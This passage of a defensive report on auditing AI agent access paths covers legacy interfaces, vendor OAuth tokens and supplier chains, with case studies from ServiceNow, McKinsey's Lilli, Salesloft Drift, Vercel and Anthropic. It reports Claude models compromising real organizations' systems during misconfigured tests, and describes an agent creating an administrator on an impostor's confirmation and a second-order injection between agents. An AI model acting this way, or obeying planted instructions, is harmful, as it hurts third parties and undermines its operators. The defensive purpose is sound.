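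Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata, in which only 21% of organizations had a registry that updated in real time. Another 32% had records that did not update in real time, and 8% had none. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 47% of organizations could not reliably inventory all their agents. People seem readier to claim "high visibility" than a complete list, although part of the difference may be because the surveys had different respondents.

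Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and APIs, commissioned a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. It concluded that 47% of deployed agents were neither actively monitored nor secured. Executives can estimate this share only for agents they know about, so the figure does not measure how many agents are missing from the record.

Executives may also be too optimistic. In a survey reported by ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, 65% of top executives but only 35% of staff said their organization had tools or processes for responding to certain kinds of agent misuse. The question was not about inventories, but the gap is a reason to ask the people who maintain the systems as well as executives.

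Vendors including Aembit, Strata and Token Security paid for much of this research. Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* discloses that the agent-security company also funded an alliance survey with 445 responses. A sponsor that helps write the questions has a reason to ask about problems its product addresses, though the answers may still be honest.

### What scans of machines and code have counted

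Scans don't rely on people's impressions. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The figure comes from *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), published on June 23 by Snyk, which sells software security tools. In the same data, 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. Snyk also announced a product for controlling MCP servers that day, and in the announcement it gave the sample as nearly 9,700 environments (Snyk, 2026).

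The sample included early adopters of Snyk's product, but the company's public summary does not explain how the other machines got into it. One of Snyk's tools, described in *Agent Scan*, searches a computer for MCP servers and similar components. If many of the machines belonged to people who chose to run such a tool, the sample would overrepresent MCP users. The 50.8% figure is decent evidence that tool servers are common on developers' machines, but a hospital should not apply it to its own staff.

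Canale and Soulis state the finding more firmly than the original Snyk post does. They write that servers "were found" on machines outside the central inventory, while the post says only that servers "may be" installed there. Snyk's published figures count servers on machines but do not compare them with any organization's inventory.

Canale and Soulis repeat a claim from Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) that security teams see only about a third of their organization's AI. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) gives the calculation. Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to 3,044 customer accounts and found an average of 0.241 AI components per repository, of which 0.080, or a third, were models. That fraction would equal the share that security teams see only if every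 team listed all its models and nothing else, which the scan did not test. The components also include datasets and software frameworks, many of which are not access paths.

The vendor Obsidian Security counted fewer than 500 agents across its customers in late 2024 and nearly 95,000 by February 2026. Much of that growth may be real, but the count would also have risen if Obsidian had gained customers or become better at detecting agents.

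Measuring coverage would require collecting an organization's inventory first, then searching its systems independently and comparing the two. None of these surveys and scans did that. The NCSC's trials of scanning products came closer for the charity with the short list of subdomains, but that was one organization and the scan covered websites.

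## Finding old and internal interfaces that reach an agent

Companies usually add agents to software that has been taking requests for years, and the older interfaces keep working. A committee approving a hospital's agent will look at the chat window but is unlikely to ask about an interface the supplier built for a simpler chatbot in 2019, or one the supplier's programs use to pass work to each other. Either might be able to carry an instruction to the agent.

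A review of these interfaces covers one platform at a time. The reviewer lists every interface on the platform, calls each one without credentials, and checks whether the documentation and the inventory include the ones that respond. The reviewer then determines whether each interface can start an agent or write the agent's standing instructions.

### How to carry out the review

No single source lists every interface, so the reviewer has to combine several.

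| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documentation | Interfaces meant for customers | Internal interfaces, and withdrawn versions that still run |
| Program code | Every route a developer defined, used or not | Anything inside a supplier's closed software |
| Gateway settings | Interfaces behind the shared entrance | Services that also answer at another address |
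| Request logs | Interfaces in use, whoever built them | Dormant interfaces |
| List of installed add-ons and updates | Software that may have brought new interfaces | Interfaces the organization built itself |

A gateway is a shared entrance that checks requests and passes them on. *API inventory management*, a set of developer's notes, warns against treating the gateway's settings as a full list of interfaces, since services behind it may expose routes that bypass it. The list should also include old versions, test copies and anything that predates the agent, because a later update may have connected them to the agent.

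Before calling any interface, the reviewer needs written permission that names the addresses to test. If a supplier hosts the platform, the supplier must agree too. Testing on a copy with invented patients is safest, because an unprotected interface may carry out any request it receives.

If the interface refuses the call for lack of credentials, it has passed this test. If it returns data or completes an action, it is open, and somebody has to decide whether it should be. A login page, for example, has to be open, unlike a program that cancels appointments. An error about the content of the request is harder to interpret, because the software may have started processing the request before checking who sent it, so a developer should look at the code. The reviewer should also repeat the calls from inside the hospital's network, because some interfaces can be reached only from there.

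For each interface that requires a credential, the reviewer then records which credential it accepts, who holds it, and how the interface determines which user a request is for. The reviewer can't learn any of this from a test without credentials.

The comparison with the documentation and the inventory might look like this for the hospital:

| Interface | Answers | In supplier's documentation | In inventory | Next step |
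|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat endpoint | yes | yes | yes | Check that the entry is still right |
| Agent's email address | yes | yes | no | Add an entry and decide whether to keep the path |
| Old chatbot interface | yes | no | no | Add an entry and ask the supplier what it reaches |
| Text-message line | no | no | yes | Confirm that it is off and mark the entry closed |

The reviewer can check whether an interface can start an agent by sending it a harmless request in the test copy and looking for a new run in the agent's log. If no run appears, the interface may still start an agent when a request names a particular workflow, so someone who knows the code should also follow the request through any queue to the program that picks it up.

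To find interfaces that can change the agent's standing instructions, the reviewer looks up the database account each interface uses, lists the tables that account can write to, and compares them with the tables the agent reads when a session starts. Any interface that can write to one of those tables goes to the top of the list, because standing instructions carry more authority than a single request. On a supplier's closed platform, the hospital cannot see these accounts or queues, so it has to ask the supplier about both in writing.

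### ServiceNow's chatbot interface

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to handle internal requests, such as orders for equipment. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches an employee's message to a fixed workflow, called a topic, and follows the steps a developer set. People long saw the chatbot as fairly low risk because it worked this way, according to Willing (2026) in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*.

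In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found that a stranger could run AI agents as any user through the Virtual Agent API, the interface that lets employees reach ServiceNow's chatbot from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to AppOmni, all of these programs call the same endpoint, and each sends an identifier for its channel. ServiceNow uses the identifier to find a record called a provider, which specifies how to check the calling program and identify the employee who is writing. A reviewer who counted endpoints would find only one, however many programs used it.

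When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it wanted other companies' agents to work with them, so it added new providers to the chatbot's interface and a separate interface for requests between agents. The separate interface accepted only callers with a ServiceNow account. It rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue, where a built-in topic started the agent. Costello worked out that a caller could reach the same topic through the chatbot's older interface, which did not require an account.

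The new providers made two checks, and neither established who was calling. The first relied on a secret to identify the calling program, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer and never changed it. The second matched the request to an employee by email address, without requiring a password or a second factor. Anyone who knew the secret and an employee's address could act as that employee at any customer where these providers were active. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication didn't prevent this because they protect a login page, and these requests never went through one.

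Costello considered this a small risk by itself. An impostor could at most message a human support worker, whose reply went to an address the impostor didn't control. Agents made the risk far more serious because they can act on a message whether or not the sender sees a reply. In Costello's demonstration, an example agent that came with ServiceNow's software created a new account and made it an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each change but accepted it from the same impostor.

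An agent could run as long as it was active and the caller had the right permissions. AppOmni describes a general belief that, outside testing, an agent could run only if somebody had deployed it to a channel with ServiceNow's AI features switched on. A customer who had listed every agent's channels and correctly written "none" beside the example agent would have wrongly concluded that nobody could use it. Checking would have been hard, because ServiceNow prevents customers from using its design tool to open the topic that starts agents.

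AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later ServiceNow replaced the secret, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. The Stack notes that ServiceNow kept its advisory on a customer-only portal. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, followed on January 12, 2026, and MITRE (2026) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. Customers who run the software themselves need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

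AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. The company sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so its claim deserves some caution, but the flaw was almost certainly serious, given its severity score.

ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) attributes the flaw to weak authentication in the legacy chatbot. AppOmni's more detailed account puts the weakness in the new providers, which means a careful review of the chatbot before they were added might have found nothing wrong. The hospital should therefore review an old interface again whenever an update adds something that uses it.

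A call without credentials would probably have failed here too, because the provider expected the secret. The reviewer would have had to ask who else held that secret, and ServiceNow would have had to answer truthfully.

Customers still need the inventory entry after the fix. AppOmni mentions no change to the topic that starts agents, so customers should assume that an active agent can still run without a channel if the caller has the permissions. ServiceNow's management console flags active agents unused for more than 90 days, which gives reviewers a quick list to check.

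Agents can also start each other. In earlier research that CyberScoop describes, AppOmni found that ServiceNow's default settings grouped agents into teams and let them discover one another. A user with few privileges could leave instructions in a data field, and an agent working for a user with more privileges would later read them and call other agents to carry them out. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on. ServiceNow confirmed that the grouping was intentional and updated its documentation. A reviewer who finds that an interface can start one harmless agent should also check which other agents that agent can call.

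### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched an internal AI platform called Lilli in 2023. McKinsey's staff of more than 43,000 use it for chat, document analysis and searches of the firm's research, and it handles over 500,000 prompts a month. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent any credentials.

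CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for Lilli's API. The documentation covered over 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication. One of these saved users' searches to a database and had a SQL injection flaw, an old type of programming error that lets outsiders insert their own database commands. CodeWall says its agent could read and write the whole production database within two hours.

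Lilli's system prompts were in that database, so an intruder could have changed the platform's standing instructions without releasing new code. CodeWall does not report changing any.

The endpoint for saving searches was dangerous because of the database access behind it. A reviewer who judged it only by its function would have put it near the bottom of the list. D'Angelo makes a similar point in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* about storing prompts and search settings as ordinary data. D'Angelo's company, Promptfoo, sells tools for testing AI applications.

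According to CodeWall, McKinsey received a warning on March 1 and the next day closed all the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorized party, had accessed client data or confidential client information. ig.technology also reports McKinsey's assurance that the underlying files were in separate storage and never at risk. McKinsey's statement does not mention the prompts.

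CodeWall claims that 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts could be reached. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible but the scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its figures could be counts of database rows rather than records that its agent retrieved. Kiledjian distinguishes between what an intruder could have reached, what the agent opened and what it copied. CodeWall mostly describes what could be reached, while McKinsey mostly describes what was accessed, so both accounts could be true.

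Kiledjian also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. That depends on whether the organization logs changes to its database and keeps earlier versions of its prompts.

It is also unclear how many system prompts an intruder could have rewritten. CodeWall counted 95 prompt and model configurations across 12 types of model. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes these as 95 writable system prompts. But CodeWall lists the 95 among its agent's findings beyond the database, and says separately that the system prompts were inside the database.

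The sources also disagree about whether the test was permitted. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) places it within McKinsey's program for reporting vulnerabilities, which invites outsiders to probe designated systems. Kiledjian could not confirm that Lilli's production systems were among them, and argues that a disclosure policy does not by itself authorize anyone to explore a production database. A hospital can avoid this dispute if its written permission names the systems that may be tested.

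The doubts are mainly about how much data was exposed, and they weaken the case for reviewing interfaces much less, although the figures of 22 open endpoints and over 200 documented ones come from CodeWall alone. If those figures are right, at most 11% of the endpoints were open, and someone with the documentation and permission to test could have called them all in an afternoon. CodeWall says that Lilli ran for more than two years without McKinsey's own scanners finding a problem. Scanners look for known kinds of fault and are poorly suited to detecting whether an open endpoint is meant to be open.

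Lilli's open endpoints were documented, but such documentation is not an inventory. Developers write it for people who want to call an interface, so it explains what to send and what comes back. It does not normally identify the interface's owner, everyone who can call it, or what else its database account can change. Taking the documentation offline also leaves the endpoints open to anyone who kept a copy, so McKinsey's changes to the endpoints mattered more than blocking the page.

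### What API security knew before agents

Security teams had names for these problems well before companies deployed agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "improper inventory management" in its 2023 list of API risks. *Improper Inventory Management*, which reproduces the entry, explains that attackers usually get in through old versions or endpoints left running unpatched and with weaker security. Wallarm, which sells API security, describes the risk in *API9:2023 Improper Inventory Management* as a process problem that leads to technical failures.

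OWASP's entry also describes an API as having a "documentation blindspot" if its purpose is unclear and nobody can say whether it is a live or a test system, who should have network access to it, or which version is running. These questions work just as well for an agent platform if the reviewer also asks whether the API can start an agent or write its instructions.

The breach at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, shows how long a dormant interface can go unnoticed. In September 2022 an intruder obtained personal information about millions of current and former customers, including passport and driver's licence numbers. iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* describes the court case that ACMA, Australia's communications regulator, brought against Optus over the breach. ACMA alleges that a code change weakened the access control on an API, and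 that Optus noticed the error in August 2021, about three years after making it, but only on its main website. The same error allegedly remained on a subdomain, where the API was open to the internet although nobody was using it.

TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* lists the chances that the regulator says Optus missed: when the code went into production in 2018, when the API became reachable from the internet in 2020, and when Optus found the error on the main site. According to the court documents, the domain was "dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years" and did not need to exist.

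These are allegations. Optus has acknowledged the coding error but said it would defend the case. It also said the attacker avoided detection by imitating normal customers and switching between tens of thousands of internet addresses. The trial is due to begin in June 2027 (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*). The privacy regulator's separate penalty case was still before the court in June 2026 (Maguire, 2026, *Optus data-breach class allowed to intervene in Australian watchdog's case*).

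If the regulator is right, Optus knew about the error in August 2021 but did not fix it on the forgotten subdomain. A hospital that finds a fault in one interface should search for every other interface that runs the same code, including unused ones. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus* advises organizations to give each internet-facing domain a clear owner. Optus would then at least have had someone to ask whether the subdomain had the same error.

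### Signs of a poor review

An auditor can often spot a weak review without repeating it. If the list of interfaces matches the supplier's manual line by line, the reviewer probably copied the manual and tested nothing. If every interface on the list is newer than the agent, the reviewer most likely started from the agent's own project files and never looked at the software underneath.

"Requires authentication" is not enough detail for a note beside an interface, because it would have been true of the ServiceNow interface even while every customer held the same secret. "Saves searches" describes an endpoint's purpose but not what its database account can change. A list of agents that omits the supplier's examples, or treats an agent with no channel as unreachable, relies on the assumption that Costello disproved.

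Review dates should be checked against the platform's update history, because a single review from launch week cannot cover providers or add-ons that arrived later. The record of a repaired fault should also list where else the reviewer looked for it. A repair note that lists only one address suggests that nobody looked anywhere else.

Some interfaces will be untested because the supplier refused permission or the hospital had no safe copy to use. A good record marks them "not tested" and gives the reason. If they appear in the same column as the interfaces that passed, or don't appear at all, the auditor can't tell that they weren't tested.

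## Tracing vendor connections and borrowed credentials

A reviewer can test an interface by calling it without credentials, but learns nothing about a vendor's connection this way, because the vendor's servers present a valid credential and the hospital's systems correctly accept it. The hospital has to start from the credentials it has issued and work out who can use each one today.

### The life of a delegated token

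The hospital manager described earlier found an AI note-taker online and clicked "Allow" on its consent screen. The screen listed the requested permissions, called scopes in OAuth, which covered the manager's calendar and files. The note-taker needs only meeting times and one folder for its notes, but a scope for files may cover everything the manager can open, including documents that colleagues share with the manager later.

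The click creates a grant, a record on the authorization server that this user has given this app these scopes. The server then issues an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, an article for the security vendor Averlon, explains that Google ties both tokens to the app's client ID, which identifies requests as coming from that app. The note-taker keeps the tokens on its own servers and uses them to call Google's interfaces, so it can read the calendar even when the manager's laptop is off.

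When the access token expires, the vendor's server uses the refresh token to get a new one without prompting anyone. The vendor usually also has to send its own secret, so a thief who has only the refresh token may not be able to use it. But an intruder on the vendor's servers may well find both.

The hospital can see the grant, but not how the vendor stores the tokens, which of the vendor's staff can read them, or whether a backup contains a copy.

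A token lasts until it expires for good or until the user, an administrator or the vendor revokes it. Revoking a grant stops the refresh token, but an access token already in use may keep working until it expires if the system receiving it checks only the token's signature and date without querying the authorization server. Revocation also does not affect data the vendor has already copied.

Many events that sound as if they should end the vendor's access do not:

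| Event | Does the vendor's token stop working? |
|---|---|
| The manager changes password | On some platforms, and only for some tokens |
| The manager turns on a second login factor | Usually not |
| The manager moves to another department | No |
| The manager leaves and IT closes the account | Usually, if the token belongs to that account |
| The hospital ends its contract with the vendor | Not unless somebody also revokes the grant |
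| The vendor shuts down the product | Not necessarily, and a thief's copy may still work |
| An administrator revokes the grant | Yes, though perhaps after a delay |

The note-taker never had the manager's password, so changing the password may not affect the token. Platforms differ, so the hospital should test its own. An administrator can connect a harmless app to a test account, change the password, wait until the access token has expired, and see whether the app can still read the calendar.

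A connection can outlast the employment of the person who approved it. IT may keep a former employee's account open so that a successor can read the mail, which leaves its tokens valid too. Companies also often link two business systems through a service account, and closing the account of the administrator who clicked "Allow" does not affect that link.

A thief who uses a stolen token sends the same kind of request as the vendor. The token is valid and belongs to an approved app, so the receiving system accepts the request and logs it under the app's or the manager's name. As with the ServiceNow flaw, the requests never go through a login page. They may come from unfamiliar addresses or fetch unusual amounts of data, but the hospital will notice only if it knows what the vendor's requests normally look like.

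### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those Salesforce systems. Google's advisory on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the activity from as early as August 8 until at least August 18.

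Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That was the upper range of suspected cases at the time, not a count of confirmed thefts. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives a looser figure in its title.

The attacker first counted how many accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases each system held, and then exported records in bulk. According to Larsen and colleagues, the main aim was to collect credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People paste passwords into support cases when they ask for help. Each password found this way opens another path that revoking Drift's tokens does not close.

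The attacker deleted the export jobs afterwards, but the logs survived. Google published 20 network addresses from which the requests came. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic starts. The other two belonged to Amazon and DigitalOcean, cloud companies that a legitimate vendor might also use. Google also listed four program names that appeared in the attacker's requests. Two are the standard names of common Python libraries, and a third resembles the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool. The program names alone might not have looked odd to a customer, but anyone who knew which addresses Drift normally used would have had a fair chance of noticing the theft.

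On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application. At the time, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google reported that the attacker had also obtained tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the integration, and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

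Customers who relied on Salesloft's first assessment therefore had the wrong list of affected systems for about a week. An inventory with a single entry for Drift, "chat agent connected to Salesforce", would also have missed the mail connection. That connection needs its own entry, linked to the same vendor, so that someone who hears of a break-in at the vendor can find every system it holds credentials for. The information was available on Drift's settings page, which listed each customer's integrations.

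Google's advisory describes the attacker reading data. If a stolen token also permits writing, the thief can put text into a customer record, and any other agent that reads the record will receive that text. When the hospital sets the priority of a vendor connection, it should check whether any of its agents read from the system the vendor can write to.

### Context.ai and Vercel

An attacker reached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, through a small AI company called Context.ai. Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen to buy Drift, Vercel had no contract with Context.ai.

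In June 2025, Context.ai released an "AI Office Suite" that anyone could sign up for. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account. Both companies published accounts of what followed on April 19, 2026, and Vercel updated its own until it closed the incident on October 16. Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) agree on the outline but confirm different parts of it:

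| Question | Vercel | Context.ai |
|---|---|---|
| What happened at Context.ai? | Someone compromised its OAuth app, potentially affecting hundreds of users at many organizations | An intruder entered its Amazon servers in March and likely took some users' tokens |
| What had the employee done? | Used the tool | Apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions |
| Did Vercel's settings permit this? | Not addressed | Apparently yes |
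| How did the attacker reach Vercel? | By taking over the employee's Google Workspace account | Apparently with a stolen OAuth token |
| What did the attacker get there? | The employee's Vercel account, then internal systems and some customers' stored settings | Access to Vercel's Google Workspace |

The two accounts are compatible, though each company gives more detail about the other's failings than about its own. Context.ai's account of the sign-up is probably right, because it could see the token and the permissions, but it hedges its description of Vercel's settings, which it could not inspect. Trend Micro, a security vendor, traces the break-in at Context.ai to password-stealing malware in about February 2026, but neither company's statement mentions the malware.

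The stored settings were environment variables, which a program reads when it starts. They often include keys to databases and other services. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker decrypted variables that lacked that mark. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It warned customers that deleting a project, or even their Vercel account, would not cancel a stolen key.

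One employee's click had therefore created a chain of access from Context.ai's servers to Vercel's customers. Context.ai could act as the employee, the employee could act inside Vercel, and Vercel held keys that its customers' systems accepted. Each of these steps is an ordinary arrow in the access graph from the hospital example.

Most inventories would have missed the first arrow. A register of contracts would not have included Context.ai because there was no contract, and a list of Vercel's own agents would have omitted it because the agents ran on Context.ai's servers. Google's list of connected apps should have shown it. BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* (2026) points administrators to the Google console page where they can search for the app by its client ID. But that list records only what the platform has allowed, with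 no owner, reason or expiry date. Nobody has decided whether the connection should exist until somebody copies the entry into the inventory and fills in those fields.

Even a complete entry for Context.ai might have left out another company. Context.ai says that a third-party service, which it does not name, helped its agents act in users' other applications. A Vercel administrator looking at the grant would have had no obvious way to learn about that service.

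A contract might not have produced an earlier warning either. Context.ai discovered the intrusion in March, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the servers. It did not realize until April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. The shutdown came after the theft and would not have cancelled the stolen tokens, because Google had issued them and only Google could refuse them. Neither company says when the attacker first used the token.

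### Contractors and suppliers around Anthropic

Anthropic had three problems of this kind in 2026, involving a contractor, ordinary business software and a testing partner. The evidence for them varies in quality.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable of cyberattacks for general release, and offered it to a limited number of companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. The article relies on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg saw.

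According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed by Fortune (2026), one member of the group was, or worked for, an Anthropic contractor and had access through that work. The group then guessed where the model was, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The account says the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks.

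Anthropic has confirmed much less. On April 22, it told PYMNTS that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. According to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had reported by April 28 that it had revoked the access. That implies there was some access, but Anthropic's published statements do not confirm the contractor's role, the guessed location or how long the group used the model.

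If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic's list of approved companies would have been accurate but would not have shown everyone who could use the model. The contractor's login opened more than the job required, and only a secret address protected the rest. The hospital could have the same problem if support contractors for its agent platform can open any customer's system once they know its address. It should ask the vendor which systems a contractor's login can open, as well as which ones contractors are supposed to use.

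In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's DOGE office, announced that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and HR, and that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's program for outside security researchers. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

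Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. That account and the "under 12 hours" figure can both be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the vendors' software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

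凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in the Washington Post, gives the fullest account of what was exposed. Anthropic acknowledged that the systems held some business contact details for customers and partners and some basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it.

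The two companies still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the program's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Cathedral sells security tools and benefits from an alarming result, and Anthropic benefits from a mild one. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, read the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, though he called the risk common and difficult.

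Nobody has named the vendors or published the flaws, so it is unclear whether Cathedral's agents used delegated tokens, software flaws or both. Anthropic's confirmation still shows that business software gave outsiders a way into internal systems after direct attempts had failed. An inventory covering only Anthropic's models and the programs built around them would have missed that software.

The third problem arose between Anthropic and a company that built security tests for its models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during such tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing partner. Fortune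 (2026) names the security firm Irregular as Anthropic's partner in reviewing the incidents, and reports that two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) locates the faulty setting in the outside company's environment. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same partner had built all four tests. Either company could have checked for internet access by trying to open a website from a test machine. When a customer and a vendor both depend on a fact like this, the inventory should record who checks it and when they last did.

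### How to trace the connections

The hospital should start by exporting every grant from its identity system. The export should include, where available, each app's client ID, its scopes, the user who approved it, the approval date and the date of last use. Two apps can have similar names, so the client ID is the safer way to tell them apart. Vercel published the ID of Context.ai's app for this reason, and an administrator could search an export for it in seconds.

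One export is unlikely to be enough, because Salesforce, Slack and many other platforms issue their own tokens, which the hospital's main identity system may never record. Someone has to export the grants from each platform that holds data the agent uses or that can send it instructions. Vendors may also connect with API keys or service accounts, which do not appear on a list of OAuth grants. If an employee has connected a tool through a personal account, the hospital's administrators will not see it. Vercel asked individual Google account owners as well as administrators to check for the Context.ai app.

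The next step is to match the exports to contracts. Purchasing records are the usual source, and organizations that must keep a legal register of suppliers can use that too. For the hospital, part of the result might look like this:

| Connection | Grant | Contract | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling supplier | yes | yes | Compare the scopes with the work in the contract |
| AI note-taker | yes | no | Ask the manager what it is for, then decide whether to keep it |
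| Former transcription service | yes | ended in March | Find out what still depends on it, then revoke it |
| Agent platform's support team | none found | yes | Ask how its staff get in |

The note-taker is in the same position as Context.ai was at Vercel. The transcription service still has a working token because someone ended the contract but didn't revoke the grant, which was a separate job. The support team can rewrite the agent's system prompt using a support token issued by the vendor's own platform, although its row shows a contract without a grant, which could be misread as no access. A reviewer who started from the grants and never looked at the remaining contracts would have missed this access.

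If there are hundreds of rows, the hospital can rank the connections by authority, as it does its other paths. It should also review connections with broad read access early, because the Drift thief found credentials in ordinary records.

Matching shows which companies the hospital has let in, but each of them may have let in others. The hospital should therefore send every vendor with a significant connection a short set of questions:

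1. Which of our systems do you hold credentials for, including any that our staff connected themselves?
2. Where do you store those credentials, and how many of your staff can read or use them?
3. Which other companies can use them or reach our data, and what does each one do?
4. How do your support staff and contractors get into our systems, and what else can their logins open?
5. What happens to our tokens when a trial or a product ends?

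A truthful answer from Context.ai to the third question would have revealed the unnamed service behind its agents. The Mythos case suggests the fourth question. Vendors often answer with a security certificate or a link to a public list of subcontractors. These can be useful, but a public list covers all of the vendor's customers and may not show which subcontractors handle the hospital's credentials. It may also omit individual contractors.

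The hospital should ask the vendor the same questions about its subcontractors, then about their subcontractors, until the chain ends or nobody can answer. A small vendor may not know how many people at its hosting company could read its stored tokens.

Vendors' answers belong in the inventory, but they are weaker evidence than the hospital's own exports. Salesloft's first statement about who was affected turned out to be too narrow, and nothing suggests that it was dishonest. Each fact about a vendor should therefore carry a note of how the hospital knows it. For the scheduling supplier, the record might read:

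| Fact | How the hospital knows |
|---|---|
| The token can read and change appointments | Seen in the export of December 1, 2026 |
| Eleven support staff can use the connection | The supplier's written answer of December 3 |
| A second company hosts the supplier's servers | The supplier's written answer of December 3 |
| Who at the hosting company can read the token | Unknown; the supplier has asked and had no reply |
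| Whether anyone has copied the token | The hospital cannot see this |

The last two rows should stay in the record even though they are unanswered. Without them, a later reader will assume that eleven people can use the connection, when the hospital knows only that the supplier has counted eleven.

The hospital can also use the unknown rows to decide which records to ask for in advance. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analyzed Anthropic's July disclosure, warns that the party that caused the harm may hold the record needed to establish what happened, and may not look at it until someone outside gives it a reason. If the hospital wants the supplier to keep logs of who used the token and hand them over after an incident, it should put that in the contract beforehand. No contract covers the note-taker, which is a good reason to sign one or revoke the grant.

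## Tracing plugins, tool servers and content that carries instructions

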